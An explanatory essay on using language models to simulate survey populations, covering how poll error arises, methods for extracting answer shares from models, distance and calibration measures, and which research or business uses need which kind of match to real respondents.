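# Matching language-model simulations to real populations, and the ethics of biased pre-training data

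## Simulating a population with a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a description of a person and a survey question, it will produce the sort of answer that person might give. Since about 2022, researchers, pollsters and companies have collected such answers in bulk and treated them as evidence about real people, mostly because this is cheaper and faster than surveying them. One such answer is called a simulated respondent, and a set of them is a simulated sample, or a "silicon sample" in much of the literature. The simulator consists of the model, the prompt, the personal descriptions and the method for reading off a reply. Judging whether the answers match what people would have said takes some knowledge of both surveys and models.

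### What a survey measures

A survey starts from a population, the people whose views it aims to measure. For the August 2026 poll documented in Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), that is everyone aged 18 or over living in the United States outside institutions such as prisons. Pew cannot ask them all, so it asks a probability sample, a group chosen at random in which nearly every adult had a chance of being included. It mails letters to random addresses from a Postal Service list and invites the adult in each household with the next birthday. People cannot volunteer, as they can for opt-in polls, which are cheaper. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees methods at Pew, acknowledges in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) that opt-in polls can do about as well on a simple question about all adults, but they have produced false figures for young adults and for rare behaviours.

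Because respondents are selected by chance, another sample would have given slightly different shares. This variation is called sampling error. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error on a share near one half is about 98/√*n* percentage points, or 1.4 points for Pew's 5,166 respondents. The published margin is 1.6 points because weighting reduces precision.

Nonresponse is the harder problem. The overall response rate for this Pew poll was about 3%. Only 12% of households answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited onward agreed to join the panel, 40% of the joiners were still active, and 92% of the panel members invited to this poll answered it. Pollsters usually correct for nonresponse with weights. If a group makes up 10% of the population and 5% of the respondents, each of its members counts double. Pew weights to outside benchmarks for age, education,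 race, religion, party and 2024 vote, among others. But weighting only corrects imbalances on traits that have a benchmark. If people who answer polls differ from others of the same age, schooling and party, that difference stays in the data. So the ground-truth distribution, the real answer shares against which one judges a simulator, is itself an estimate.

These problems are worse for small groups. The same poll reached 252 people born in 2001 or later, and the margin of error for them is 7.5 points. Error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing that margin to 1.6 points would take about 22 times as many people from this group, or some 5,500, which is more than the whole national sample. Pollsters can oversample small groups instead. Pew Research Center, for example, invited every non-Hispanic Asian adult on its panel, then weighted the group back to its true share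 of the population. Pollsters still have to find and pay these people, and pay more to those who are harder to reach. A cheap substitute for surveying is most tempting for these groups, and the ethical objections to it are also strongest for them.

### What the model contributes

Software splits the pre-training corpus, a very large body of text, into tokens (words or pieces of words). During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. Formally, the model is a conditional probability distribution, *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁). *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, while changing "come" to "eat" reverses that. To generate text, the program draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how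 often the program draws a token other than the most likely one.

A model that has had only this training is a base model. It continues any kind of document, in whatever voice the document seems to have. Developers then train most models further to follow instructions and suit human preferences, which produces post-trained models, the kind behind chatbots. This second stage matters a good deal for simulation. Social scientists often overlook it, according to Lyman et al. (2025) in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment*.

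A persona, which is a description placed in the prompt, steers either kind of model towards a particular sort of person. It can be as short as one label, such as "Democrat", or as long as a full interview. A detailed persona meant to reproduce one real individual is called a "digital twin".

### From a profile to a percentage

Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a stake in the outcome, describes a simple case. It turns the characteristics of each of 1,500 respondents to one of its own polls into a persona. Each prompt contains a persona, a question on approval of President Trump, and five possible replies, running from strong approval to strong disapproval, plus "don't know". The order of the scale is reversed at random, as in the live poll. The model picks one reply for each persona, and the firm tallies the results. If 600 of the 1,500 replies are "strongly disapprove",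 the simulated share is 40%, which the firm can compare with the share among the real respondents.

The number of young women or retired Republicans in that sample comes from the human survey, not the model. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) gives four commercial models the profiles of real respondents to a 2024 European Union survey, and states that this exercise cannot show whether a model would get the make-up of the European population right. A simulator can also build profiles of invented people from published population shares, but those shares also come from a census or a survey.

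### Three ways of reading an answer

The tally above hides a choice. There are three common ways to get answer shares out of a model, and they can disagree badly.

One method is sampling, which means asking the model the same question many times and counting its answers. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) asks the model a question about trust in vaccines five times at a temperature of 0.7. Five answers can only give shares in steps of 20 percentage points, so a more precise estimate requires more calls. Sampling also fails if the model keeps giving the same answer. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) needed shares for about 300 airports, but found that asking for one destination at a time produced a narrow set of answers even at a high temperature.

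The second way uses the token probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. The prompt labels the options A to D, and the researcher takes the probability of each letter as the next token and rescales the four to sum to one. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) uses this procedure. Suppose the letters get 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and the other half of the probability goes to other tokens. Dividing by 0.5 gives 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. This takes a single pass through the model. But many providers reveal the probabilities of only the top few tokens, and if the model would have started with "My answer is", the probability is on "My" rather than on a letter. Models also favour some letters regardless of which options they label.

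Or one can simply ask. The prompt requests percentages for the whole group, and the model writes back, say, 70, 20, 5 and 5.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of getting a distribution of answers from a model, using the same questions. They scored each with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, so 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. GPT-4 scored 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote out a string of 30 sampled answers, and 0.550 by token probabilities. Giving every option an equal share scored 0.363, so GPT-4 beat that baseline with the first two methods but did much worse than it with token probabilities. In a cleaner test, the prompt described a biased coin and gave its probability of heads. The token probabilities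 for heads and tails were still far off, while the stated percentages and the strings of simulated flips were much closer.

Those models are old, but newer ones show the same gap between describing a distribution and producing one. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. For sampling, they let the model reply freely, as if in an interview, and had a second model sort the replies into the survey's options. In the largest pair, sampled answers had an error of 0.274 for the base model and 0.427 for the post-trained one. When the models stated percentages instead, the post-trained model did better, with an error of 0.185 against the base model's 0.223. Giving every option an equal share would have produced an error of 0.271, so even the better sampler did not improve on equal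 shares by this measure. It did beat them on a second measure that gives credit for near misses on an ordered scale. Judged by shared word pairs, the post-trained models' replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' replies were. One explanation in the paper is that a single assistant character is playing every respondent. Another is that post-training just narrows the output, with no character involved. The experiment can't distinguish between the two.

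Stated percentages do not suit every purpose. They give a group's marginal distribution, the shares for one question taken alone, so they cannot show how answers on taxes go with answers on immigration. A compromise is to ask for percentages persona by persona and average them. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reading methods over 32 million simulated answers to American and German political surveys, and this compromise matched the subgroup distributions best. For predicting individual answers, forcing the model to choose one valid option did best overall. First-token probabilities did poorly and were sensitive to how the options were presented. When the researchers relabelled or reversed the options, agreement between the runs of the larger models was 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 for the forced choice. Two studies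 can therefore use the same model and personas but reach opposite conclusions about simulation because they read the answers differently, which probably explains some of the disagreement in the literature.

### Where the practice came from

The founding paper is *Out of One, Many*, which circulated in 2022 and appeared in the journal *Political Analysis* in 2023. Its model was GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI had released in 2020. At the time most researchers discussed bias in such models as a single defect to remove. Argyle and colleagues proposed that a model holds many biases, each belonging to some group of people, and that the right persona could call up the right one. They named the property algorithmic fidelity: the degree to which the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in human subgroups. They set four criteria for it:

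- Readers cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- Readers can infer the persona from the answers.
- The answers follow naturally from the persona.
- Traits, attitudes and behaviour hang together as they do in human data.

They also gave the method its arithmetic. Write *V* for a vote and *B* for a backstory. The overall vote share is

*P*(*V*) = Σ *P*(*V* | *B*) *P*(*B*), summed over all backstories.

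On its own, GPT-3 supplies both factors, and its mix of backstories, *P*(*B*), reflects internet text. Argyle and colleagues replaced *P*(*B*) with the real respondents of the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, and kept only *P*(*V* | *B*) from the model. This correction works if the model's *P*(*V* | *B*) is accurate, and most later criticism is about whether it is.

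Their main test covered three presidential elections. Each persona was a first-person paragraph giving up to ten traits, including race, age, church attendance, ideology and party. It ended with "In 2016, I voted for", or the equivalent for another year, and the team added up the probabilities of the tokens that referred to each candidate. GPT-3's average probability of a Republican vote was 39.1% for 2012, compared with 40.4% among the ANES respondents. It was 43.2% compared with 47.7% for 2016, and 47.2% compared with 41.2% for 2020, an election held after GPT-3's training text ended. The predicted vote matched the respondent's reported vote in 85% of cases for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020.

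These numbers are good, but the persona already included the person's party, and a rule that assigned votes by party alone would also do well. When the team removed traits in turn, party was a better predictor than ideology, though no single trait explained all of the model's success. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans. For pure independents, whose party doesn't indicate how they will vote, it was 59%, 62% and 53%, the last barely above chance. Argyle and colleagues reply, fairly, that independents are hard for anyone to predict, but they are also the people about whom a simulation would have given a pollster new information.

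Two further studies sampled text instead of reading probabilities. In one, GPT-3 and 2,107 real people each listed four words describing Republicans and Democrats. Human judges thought that people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly 60.1% of the time from the human lists and 52.8% from GPT-3's, where chance was 33%. In the other study, GPT-3 saw a respondent's answers to eleven ANES questions and supplied the twelfth. The associations between pairs of items were close in strength to those in the human data, with an average difference of −0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. Argyle and colleagues, whose word-list study cost $29, concluded that researchers in American politics could use simulated samples to explore hypotheses before paying for human subjects.

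### Who uses simulated samples in 2026

The computer scientist Ben Recht, who is openly baffled by the enthusiasm for these simulations, counts several sought-after start-ups and hundreds of papers (Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*). Academics mostly want simulated samples for trying out questionnaires, exploring data and running hypothetical scenarios. The money is in market research. Simile, which builds AI "twins" for companies to question in place of customers, raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, according to a July report (Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*). Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs have tested simulated shoppers against 57 surveys in which 9,300 people rated ideas for personal-care products (Popular AI (2026), in *Can AI predict what customers will buy?*).

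Political campaigns use simulated focus groups, chiefly to test messages and positions. Claudio Novelli, a Yale researcher interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), accepts them for internal brainstorming but would keep them out of decisions such as whether to enter an alliance. Pew declines to use them for its published findings. In its own trial, digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, in *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys*). Kennedy thinks the imitation may improve, but says in the Pew Research Center interview that this would not change the policy, because the point of a poll is to ask people.

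## What it means for a simulator to match a population

A simulator can reproduce a national percentage from a survey and still get the difference between young and old respondents backwards. It can also get both right but predict individuals' answers no better than a guess based on their age and party. So saying that a simulation "matched" a survey means little without specifying which feature matched.

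### Who is simulated, and how they answer

Let *X* be a person's traits, such as age, region and party, and *Y* that person's answers to a questionnaire. The population is then a joint distribution *P*(*x*, *y*), the share of people who have traits *x* and give answers *y*. It factors into *P*(*x*)*P*(*y* | *x*), where *P*(*x*) is the share of people with traits *x* and *P*(*y* | *x*) is how those people answer. A simulator has the same form, *Q*(*x*)*Q*(*y* | *x*), where *Q*(*x*) is the mix of personas and *Q*(*y* | *x*) is how the model answers when the prompt contains persona *x*. The notation follows *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026), a review of when simulated answers can support conclusions about real people. Argyle and colleagues' formula for a vote share has the same two factors in different notation.

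*Q* describes a whole procedure, so changing the model version, the order of options or the rule for handling refusals gives a new *Q*. A match found for the old *Q* may not hold for the new one. *P* also needs to be defined for a specific population, date and question wording.

Errors in the two factors can cancel. Write *p*(*g*) and *q*(*g*) for the real and simulated shares of group *g*, and *μ*(*g*) and *ν*(*g*) for the real and simulated support within it. The error in overall support is

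Σ [*q*(*g*) − *p*(*g*)] *ν*(*g*) + Σ *p*(*g*) [*ν*(*g*) − *μ*(*g*)].

The first sum is the error from simulating the wrong mix of people, and the second is the error from giving them the wrong answers. In Hou and Wang's example, two groups of equal size have 30% and 70% support, so the true total is 50%. The simulator draws 70% of its personas from the first group and overstates support by 10 points in both. Its total is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% = 52%, only 2 points too high, because the wrong mix contributes −8 points and the wrong answers +10. Correcting only the mix would raise the total to 60% and the error to 10 points.

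Copying personas from real respondents, as Argyle and colleagues and Verasight did, takes care of most of the first sum and does nothing about the second. And even with exactly the right mix of people, a correct total can hide bad answers:

| | Share of population | Real support | Simulated support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Group B | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Everyone | 100% | 56% | 56% |

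The simulator is 10 points too high for A and 40 points too low for B. Since A is four times as large as B, the errors cancel exactly in the bottom row, and someone who checked only that row would miss them. In reality B is 30 points more supportive than A, but in the simulation it is 20 points less supportive.

Errors for small groups are the easiest to miss, because a group's error affects the total in proportion to the group's size. A 40-point error for a group that is 2% of the population moves the total by 0.8 points, less than the sampling error of most national polls. An accurate national figure is therefore very weak evidence that a simulation is accurate for an underrepresented group. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, recall that Verasight's first simulated samples came within four points of the real totals on familiar political questions but had many subgroup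 errors.

The error in the gap between two groups is the difference between the groups' errors, here −40 − 10 = −50 points. If a simulator overstates support by 10 points in both groups, the errors cancel and the gap is exactly right, even though both percentages are wrong. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) cites a study of six models in which shared errors cancelled in this way. The same study found that agreement between models can hide an error they share, so getting the same answer from a second model is a weak check.

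Studying the simulator alone cannot show whether it matches a population. Two populations might have identical traits but different opinions, and the simulator would produce the same output for both. Researchers need human answers, or some assumption about them, to tell which population the simulator resembles.

### The average, the spread and two distances

Many evaluations compare averages, which can match even when the distributions differ. Suppose that on a five-point scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, the real shares are 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and the simulated shares are 0%, 10%, 80%, 10% and 0%. Both averages are 3, but the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 1.2 for the real answers and 0.2 for the simulated ones. A campaign that used the simulation to estimate how many people feel strongly would get 0% instead of 20%.

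Total variation distance detects this. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, which here is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.40. This means 40% of the simulated respondents would have to change their answers for the two sets to match.

Total variation measures how many answers must move but not how far. Wasserstein distance accounts for both. On a scale with equal steps, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated cumulative shares, where the cumulative share at each point is the share of answers at or below it. Here the real cumulative shares are 10%, 30%, 70%, 90% and 100%, and the simulated ones are 0%, 10%, 90%, 100% and 100%. The differences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so the distance is 0.6 scale points, which is the average move per respondent needed to turn one distribution into the other. Some papers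 divide by the length of the scale, which is 4 here, and would report 0.15.

The choice of distance can change which simulator looks better. Suppose everyone in a population answers "strongly agree" on a five-point scale. One simulator has everyone answer "agree", and another has everyone answer "strongly disagree". Total variation distance is 1 for both, while Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. For answers with no order, such as a choice of party, total variation is the natural measure.

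A simulator can match a population's averages fairly well without matching its distributions. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished 2010 experiment in which Korean shoppers responded to 12 promotions for instant noodles. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean purchase quantities across the promotions had a correlation of 0.77 with the shoppers' means, but its distributions of quantities were 1.467 units from theirs by Wasserstein distance. A baseline that ignored the promotions and always returned the pooled human distribution was closer, at 0.641, than every model tested. The models did much better on brand choice, where several beat the same baseline, so a good or bad result on one type of answer need not hold for another.

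The total variance in a population's answers is the average variance among people with the same traits plus the variance between the average answers of people with different trait profiles. A simulator can make one part too large and the other too small. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured the second part on 15 attitude questions from the European Social Survey, using 14,000 simulated respondents, each built from the traits and values of one real respondent. Those characteristics explained 19% of the variance in the real people's answers. In the simulations, they produced variance equal to 62% of the total human variance with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with GPT-5-mini. Repeating the same prompt added only about 12% of the variation that the profiles leave unexplained in people. Simulated respondents with different profiles therefore differed too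 much, and those with the same profile differed too little. Comparing total variances could miss this because the two errors partly offset each other.

### Answers that belong to the same person

Researchers often use surveys to study how answers to different questions are related. For example, they ask whether people who distrust doctors also refuse vaccines, or they sort respondents into types. A simulator used for this work has to match the population's joint distribution of answers, and matching the share of people who give each answer to each question does not guarantee that.

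Putting each question to the model separately makes the problem worse, and Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) note in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* that most earlier studies did this. Suppose that, of 100 people with identical traits, 50 support both policy 1 and policy 2 and the other 50 support neither. A simulator that draws the two answers independently can get the share of support for each policy exactly right, but on average it will produce 25 people who support both, 25 who support neither, and 50 who support just one. The covariance between the answers falls from 0.25 to 0, and the slope of a regression of one on the other falls from 1 to 0.

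Asking the questions independently removes the correlation between answers among simulated people with the same profile. Some correlation remains in the full sample because profiles differ. For example, if simulated Democrats favour both policies more than simulated Republicans do, the two answers will still be correlated overall.

The shares of people who say yes to each of two questions usually don't determine how many say yes to both. If those shares are *p* and *q*, the share who say yes to both can be anything from max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) to min(*p*, *q*). Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, calculated this range for credit-card debt and car loans in a 2019 Pew survey. The share with both could be anywhere from 0 to 40.6%, and the observed share was 28.0%. They then had Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer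 option, simulate the answers in sequence, giving it the simulated answer on card debt when it predicted the answer on car loans. In the simulated answers, the share with both was 16.1%. Part of the shortfall came from Jev's estimate of the share with car loans, which was off by 10 percentage points.

Wu and Xiao's other test doesn't require human answers to the questions being simulated. If a model's predictions all came from one coherent joint distribution, asking about the car loan first and the card debt second would produce the same population as asking in the reverse order. The two populations differed by a total variation distance of 8.8% for the debt questions and 11.9% for a set of questions on race relations. At least one of two such populations must be at least half that distance from the truth, so even without the survey, we know that one of the race simulations had an error of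 at least about 6%. The actual errors, measured against the survey, were 24% and 31%. The test catches only some failures, since a simulator can pass it and still be wrong.

Showing the model its earlier answers can help it stay consistent, but can also make its answers too consistent. Among men who described themselves as having traditional values, 56% said that men and women are similar in workplace abilities, compared with 78% of other men. Jev predicted 16% and 81%, exaggerating a real but modest association into something close to a stereotype. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites similar findings, including simulated philosophers whose views correlate too strongly across questions.

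There also seems to be a trade-off between matching the share of people who give each answer and matching the correlations between answers. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) trained models on survey data either one question at a time or as a sequence that included the respondent's earlier answers. It checked the results with Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistent answers on one theme are, which normally lies between 0 and 1. In one test on countries absent from the training data, the single-question model's alpha was off by 0.49 and the sequential model's by 0.09. But the sequential model did worse on the answer shares in 11 of 12 comparisons. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found the same trade-off in a baseline that used no language model. Drawing each answer independently from the human shares matched the distributions better than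 any other baseline, but matched the correlations worst.

Kumagae and Kaneko compare whole respondents. They treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a point, measure the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated one, and take the 95th percentile of those distances. They then divide by the same figure for real respondents and their nearest real neighbours, so a second human sample scores 1.00. On two American surveys, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. Drawing each answer independently from the human shares, which ignores how answers combine, scored 1.16 and 1.25, better than any of the six models on the same survey. A Gaussian copula, a statistical model that takes both the shares and the pairwise correlations from human data, scored 1.04 and 1.09. Both baselines used data from the same respondents they were scored against, so they are more useful as reference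 points than as a fair comparison. Two stronger models did slightly better than independent draws on one of the surveys, but none of the settings tested beat the copula.

### Better shares, poor correlations

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly that a simulator can match a population in one way but not in another. It tests two ways of steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, towards ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. One is a persona in the prompt, and the other is OpinionGPT, a set of versions fine-tuned on Reddit posts from forums such as r/AskAGerman. Each steered version gave 500 answers to each of 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes.

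Fine-tuning matched the human answer shares more closely than personas did, with an average distance of 0.198 compared with 0.219, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Both improved on the unsteered model.

The team then tested whether answers to different questions moved together across groups as they do in the survey. If groups that value religion more also value obedience more, the two questions correlate. They computed this correlation for every pair of questions with ordered answers, in both the human and simulated data, and compared the results. The agreement was 0.158 for personas and 0.090 for fine-tuning, which reversed the order of the two methods. Random halves of the human respondents agreed at 0.999, and a version with its structure scrambled scored about 0. When the team pooled the questions into 12 broad topics, personas reached 0.240 and the fine-tuned versions fell to −0.018.

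Asking the questions separately can't explain this reversal, because the correlations are between the average answers of ten groups, not between the answers of individuals, and separate questioning leaves group averages intact. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling answers among members of the same group does not change this kind of score. In their data, independent draws from the human shares scored 0.994, almost the maximum. So Williams and colleagues found that the simulation misrepresents how groups differ from each other, and any failure to link one person's answers would be an additional error. Their study used a single small model and only ten groups, so the exact numbers may not generalise, but the reversal is still a good reason not to infer one kind of match from another.

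Of the 27 empirical studies in Hou and Wang's review, only five tested joint structure, while 23 tested answer shares and 19 tested differences between groups. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* is a broader test, comparing 15 models with seven surveys on five types of statistical pattern.

### Matching the individual

Predicting what each person would say can conflict with reproducing the population's distribution of answers. Suppose 70% of people with some profile say yes. A simulator that always answers yes is right for 70% of individuals, the best possible score given only the profile, but its simulated share of yes answers is 100%. A simulator that answers yes at random 70% of the time gets the share right, but is right for only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of individuals.

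Suchecki and Florès's simulated respondents look more like the first simulator. Suchecki and Florès estimated the average answer of real people with each profile. The simulated answers correlated with that average at 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini. Real people's answers correlated with it at only 0.44, because people deviate from what their traits would suggest. The simulated answers correlated less with those of the specific person behind each persona, at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. The models mostly produced the typical answer for the profile. That may be good enough to rank broad segments of a population, but it is a poor basis for calling the result a digital twin.

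### Three meanings of "calibration"

In forecasting, a source of probabilities is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so that about 70% of the cases to which it assigns 70% turn out to be yes. In the example of groups A and B, a simulator that assigned 56% to every person would be perfectly calibrated but would erase the difference between the groups. Evaluators therefore also use scoring rules that reward both calibration and detail. In a common rule, the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for the answer given and 0 for the others. Stating the true probabilities gives the lowest expected penalty. If the true chance of a yes is 70%, stating 70% has an expected penalty of 0.42, and stating 100% has one of 0.60.

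One also has to specify what the probability describes. As Wu and Xiao point out, "60% yes" could mean that six in ten such people always say yes, or that each of them would say yes six times out of ten. A survey that asks each person only once cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Survey statisticians use "calibration" to mean weighting a sample until it matches known population totals, as pollsters do to correct for nonresponse. Calibrating a simulator this way changes *Q*(*x*) but not *Q*(*y* | *x*). This step turned 52% into 60% in Hou and Wang's example. It may not completely fix the mix of people, since weights that match the totals for age and for sex separately can still give the wrong number of young women.

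For simulation, the most important sense of matching is adjustment to human answers. Researchers can adjust the simulator itself, through its prompts, its training or the way it converts output into answers, or they can leave the simulated answers alone and correct an estimate made from them. Hou and Wang stress that the second approach can correct an average without changing any of the simulated records. Anyone who then uses those records to study something else inherits the original errors. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call changes to the simulator heuristic, meaning that they are useful for exploration but usually lack the statistical guarantees that a confirmatory study needs.

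Adjustment also corrects only the statistics it targets. When Kumagae and Kaneko made the simulated answer shares match the human ones for each question within each group, the models' scores improved to between 1.13 and 1.23, better than independent draws but still worse than the copula. The answers to each question now had the right frequencies, but they still did not combine within each simulated person as well as they should.

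### Error in the human benchmark

Nobody observes *P* directly. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026, with a margin of sampling error of 1.8 points. If a simulator differs from such a poll by 1.5 points, the error could be in the poll. That margin does not include errors from nonresponse.

An individual's answers also vary. In one interview-based study that Hou and Wang review, people who answered the same questions twice gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. A simulator that matched their first answers 75% of the time would therefore be close to the practical limit.

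Sampling error makes every simulator look worse than it is, especially for small groups. If opinion in a group is evenly split and the benchmark includes 100 of its members, a simulator with exactly the right shares would still appear to be off by about 4 points on average. To account for this, researchers can compare one human sample with another in the same way, as Williams and colleagues did with their split halves, and judge the simulator against that result.

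The lack of a statistically significant difference between simulated and human answers does not establish a match, because almost any simulator would pass that test with a small enough benchmark. Hou and Wang recommend fixing a tolerance in advance, say 5 points, and claiming a match only if a confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within it. For the group of 100, the 90% interval usually used for this test extends about 8 points either way, so even an observed difference of zero would not establish a match to within 5 points. It is therefore hard to show whether a simulator works for the groups with the least survey data.

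### More simulated answers, same bias

Simulated respondents are cheap, and it is easy to think that a sample of a million must be accurate. For *M* independent simulated answers, the expected squared error of the average is

*σ*²/*M* + (simulated mean − true mean)²,

where *σ*² is the variance of a single simulated answer. Increasing *M* shrinks the first term. It does nothing to the second, which is the simulator's bias.

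Simulating more answers can make the result more misleading. Hou and Wang consider a true share of 45% and a simulator whose own share is 50%. A standard 95% confidence interval contains the true value 81.4% of the time with 100 simulated answers, but only 10.9% of the time with 1,000, because the interval narrows around the simulator's 50%.

Asking one persona many times helps even less, because it adds no new people. Kumagae and Kaneko also generated 10,000 respondents to cover each group of 100 real ones. The three models they tested at that size still scored between 1.09 and 1.13, while independent draws from the human shares fell to 1.003.

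Ignoring a simulation's bias can make an estimate that combines simulated and real data worse than one from the real data alone. Hou and Wang give the example of a human survey with a standard error of 5 points and a large simulation with a standard error of 1 point and a bias of 10 points. Weighting the two by their apparent precision would give the simulation 96% of the weight, and the combined estimate would typically be off by nearly 10 points, about twice as much as the survey alone. The best weight for the simulation is about 20%, which reduces the typical error only from the survey's 5 points to 4.5. Choosing that weight requires knowing roughly how large the bias is, and estimating the bias again requires human answers.

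## Which uses require a match, and of what kind

People who run simulations treat the simulated answers as estimates of what real people think or would do. Errors in those estimates become errors in the decisions based on them, so a simulator must match the population on whatever feature the decision depends on.

How well a simulation must match a real population depends on its use. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, distinguish three kinds of use. Exploratory use covers generating hypotheses and checking the wording of questions. Substitutive use replaces a human sample with a simulated one in a comparison between groups or experimental conditions. Predictive use forecasts how a population will respond to a policy or product before it is introduced.

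### Whether the premises hold

The premise that users read simulated answers as estimates of real people is true by definition of substitutive use but often false of exploratory use. If a model misreads a draft question, the researcher can check the wording for ambiguity without estimating how many people would misread it. Hou and Wang recommend following up with interviews of real people. The test is less informative when the model finds no problem. Kutzner and colleagues cite evidence that models trained to answer helpfully are hard to instruct to mimic a lack of ability, so a model may have no trouble with a question that would confuse many respondents.

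Predictive use is harder to classify. Recht distinguishes a measurement, which must be tied to something that exists and can be quantified, from a forecast of something that has not happened yet. He sees nothing wrong with forecasting an election from a model without talking to any voters. By that standard, a simulated sample could forecast an election well even if its members answered questions as no real voter would, but its predicted vote count would still have to match the real one.

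The other premise, that errors carry over into decisions, doesn't always hold, even for large errors. Suppose a company will launch a product if at least 30% of customers would buy it. If the simulation gives 35% and the truth is 45%, the company still decides correctly despite an error of 10 points. If the simulation gives 32% and the truth is 28%, an error of 4 points causes a bad launch. The accuracy needed depends on how close the truth is to the threshold, which the company doesn't know in advance. Errors that consistently go in one direction are more worrying. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. A campaign relying on such responses might write separate messages for groups that largely agree, or ignore a sizable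 minority.

When researchers use simulations for exploration, later human studies catch some of the errors. Hullman and colleagues describe a "simulate-then-validate" approach, in which researchers use simulations to decide which studies to run and then draw their conclusions from human participants. The human study will show if a message the simulation favoured doesn't work, but if the simulation rejects a message that would have worked, nobody runs the study that would reveal the mistake. A fair number of false leads is therefore acceptable in a simulator used for screening, but it should rarely discard a good option.

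The same paper contrasts this with "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that a simulator agrees with people in one setting and then use it alone in a related one. Hullman and colleagues argue that agreement in the first setting cannot rule out systematic error in the second, so the approach is unsuitable for confirming a hypothesis. That seems right, and the problem is worst where there are no human answers to check against. Yet proponents recommend the approach for hard-to-reach populations, among other settings.

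### When the right order is enough

Many decisions need much less than accurate shares. A health agency choosing one of five vaccination messages only has to know which works best. If a simulator predicted twice the true effect for every message, the ranking would be the same and the agency would still choose correctly.

The best evidence for this use comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated how such samples would respond to the materials in each condition, and the team took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, about as well as pooled human forecasts did. The correlation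 remained high for studies that were unpublished at the model's training cutoff, so memory of published results cannot explain most of it. Prominent models with public weights also did well.

But the predicted effects were too large. Hou and Wang give the calibration slope as 0.56, meaning that the best linear correction would shrink a predicted difference of 10 points to 5.6. Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology who wrote about the study in 2026, estimates that the predictions were around twice the real size. The number of participants a study needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. If researchers chose a sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting the effect GPT-4 predicted, and the real effect was half that size, their actual chance would be about 29%.

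Accuracy was also lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many interventions at once), where the correlation across 606 effects was 0.39. If predictions and effects followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.85 would rank a random pair of effects correctly about 82% of the time, and 0.39 would do so about 63% of the time. Random error in the human results lowers both figures somewhat. The megastudies are closer to the health agency's problem, since the agency is comparing several interventions aimed at the same outcome. Even so, pooled expert forecasts of the megastudies were about as accurate as GPT-4's, and Bickley notes that combining human and model predictions was more accurate than using either alone. An agency that would otherwise rely on its own judgement could reasonably use such a simulator to draw up a shortlist.

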